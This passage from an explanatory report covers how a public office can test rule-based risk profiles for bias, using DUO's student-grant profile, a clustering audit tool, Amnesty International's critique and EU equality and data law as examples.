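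If the rent office has suitable records, it can fit a formula for predicting eviction to half of them and compare the formula with the experts' Rule 2 on the other half. The office should replace Rule 2 only if the formula does clearly better on that second half. It can't use this method to test the weights that express need.

### Outcomes by group

A rule base that predicts well can still put one group at a disadvantage. The basic test is to compare the share of assessed people who are selected in each group. Suppose the rent office gives grants to 720 of 2,400 employees who apply (30%) and 90 of 600 self-employed applicants (15%). The self-employed applicants are then half as likely to get a grant.

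The gap may reflect a real difference in need, so the office should find out which rule produces it. It can rerun the applications with one condition changed. If counting lost orders as a lost job raises the number of self-employed recipients from 90 to 150, their rate becomes 25%, which means that the demand for a letter of dismissal caused two thirds of the gap. The office should compare the final decisions as well as the scores, because much of the disparity in DUO's process arose when staff picked students by hand.

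Many offices lack the data for this. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, so the rent office could not simply record diagnoses to test how its rules affect people who are ill. A national statistics office can sometimes supply grouped figures, as one did for DUO. Where it can't, the analyst can search for groups that the rules treat unusually, without specifying the groups in advance.

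Holstege and colleagues adapted a clustering algorithm for this purpose, which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya had published in 2021. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a measure of treatment, such as whether the rules rate a person as high-risk, and puts everyone in one cluster.
2. The program picks the cluster in which that measure varies most. For a yes-or-no label, this is the cluster closest to an even split between the two.
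3. It divides the cluster in two by grouping people whose characteristics are most alike.
4. It keeps the division if both parts are large enough, and then repeats the process with another cluster.

A program that searches for differences will find some by chance, so Holstege and colleagues test the differences on the 20% of cases they did not use to form the clusters. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With three clusters, each difference has to be significant at about 1.7% instead of 5%. In simulations with five clusters and no real bias, the uncorrected tests gave false positives much more than 5% of the time, while the corrected tests did so at most 5% of the time. However, the corrected tests also miss more real differences.

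They then tried the tool on 214,599 students from 2014. Grouped figures on the students' migration background, which the tool did not use, allowed a check afterwards.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
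| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data formed two clusters. In the first, 17% of students were rated high-risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the second, 46% were rated high-risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In both years, the tool identified a group that contained far more of the students the profile was known to disadvantage.

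All the differences are highly significant, but that was almost guaranteed, because DUO's rule calculated the risk label from education, age and distance, and the program formed its clusters from the same three criteria. Clusters that differ in those criteria will nearly always differ in their labels, even if the rule is fair. Holstege and colleagues describe a version of this problem in their simulations and suggest a different test for users who want to rule out these built-in differences.

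The overlap with migration background is therefore the informative result, and an office without grouped figures would have missed it. Such an office would have learned only that vocational students who live near their parents get high scores, which anyone can read from the score table. The tool adds little to a rule base with three criteria. It could be more useful for one with 30, where nobody can see which combinations matter, but people still have to work out who is in the cluster and whether the treatment is justified. Holstege and colleagues also present the tool as a starting point for human assessment.

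### The argument that testing cannot justify a risk profile

Amnesty International made a much more fundamental criticism in *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026). It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule, calls the practice inherently discriminatory, and wants states to prohibit it in law enforcement, migration and social security. It also rejects the use of random samples as "ground truth", the correct answers used to build or check a profile. It argues that agencies use inaccurate and biased substitutes because the risk that a person will commit fraud cannot be reliably measured.

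The objection to random samples is partly right, because random selection removes bias from the choice of whom to check but not from the check itself. Suppose that 3% of people in each of two groups commit fraud, and that inspectors wrongly accuse 1% of the honest people in one group and 4% in the other. The measured fraud rates in a random sample will be about 4% and 7%, and a larger sample will only make this false difference more statistically significant. To find such errors, the office could have a second inspector assess the evidence without knowing the first verdict or the person's background. It should also correct the results after successful appeals.

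Random samples are still useful. They showed that DUO had no good evidence for using age or education, though for years this had not been clear from its own files. An agency that stops using random samples has to rely on such files or on its experts' opinions, which are both worse evidence. But a random sample provides stronger grounds for dropping a criterion than for using one.

Whether risk profiling is inherently discriminatory depends on what counts as a profile. Amnesty International objects to decisions that rest mainly on group statistics instead of a person's own behaviour. DUO's education factor is a clear example. The objection has much less force against the rent office's rule comparing stated income with tax records, because a discrepancy is a fact about the applicant's own file. It also has much less force against the office's grant score, which does not predict rule-breaking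 at all.

The practical alternative to profiles like DUO's is random selection, which treats everyone alike but finds far fewer cases per visit. Amnesty International replies that there is very little published evidence that risk profiling works. An agency that wants to use a profile should have to prove that it works, but few agencies have run the tests needed to do so.

### What European law asks for

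EU equality law allows a rule that discriminates indirectly only if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The tests can help to meet this standard. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 Spanish pension case in which the EU's Court of Justice found, without requiring proof of intent, that a rule based on part-time work discriminated indirectly because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women.

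| Legal question | Most useful test |
|---|---|
| Does the rule put a protected group at a disadvantage? | Selection rates by group, for each rule and for the final decision |
| Is the criterion appropriate to the aim? | A random sample that shows whether it is linked to the outcome |
| Is the criterion necessary? | Rerunning the cases without it, and comparing it with a less harmful rule |

On the last question, DUO would have had trouble defending a factor whose removal changes ten labels out of 160.

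These requirements apply whether or not a rule base counts as AI. The EU's AI Act adds obligations for high-risk AI systems, and Holstege and colleagues describe these obligations as mostly self-regulatory. The European Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether the Act's definition of AI includes rules written entirely by people. Holstege and colleagues assume it does when they list the Act among the laws that prohibit profiling like DUO's. The Act also allows organisations to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though its relationship with the GDPR remains uncertain. An office that wants to rely on this exception for hand-written rules should get legal advice before it collects any data.

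The office will need records if someone challenges a decision. It should keep every version of the rules with its dates, the reason and evidence for each criterion, the test cases and how it selected them, and the test results by group, including poor ones. DUO kept too few records for its auditors to trace how it had set the weights.
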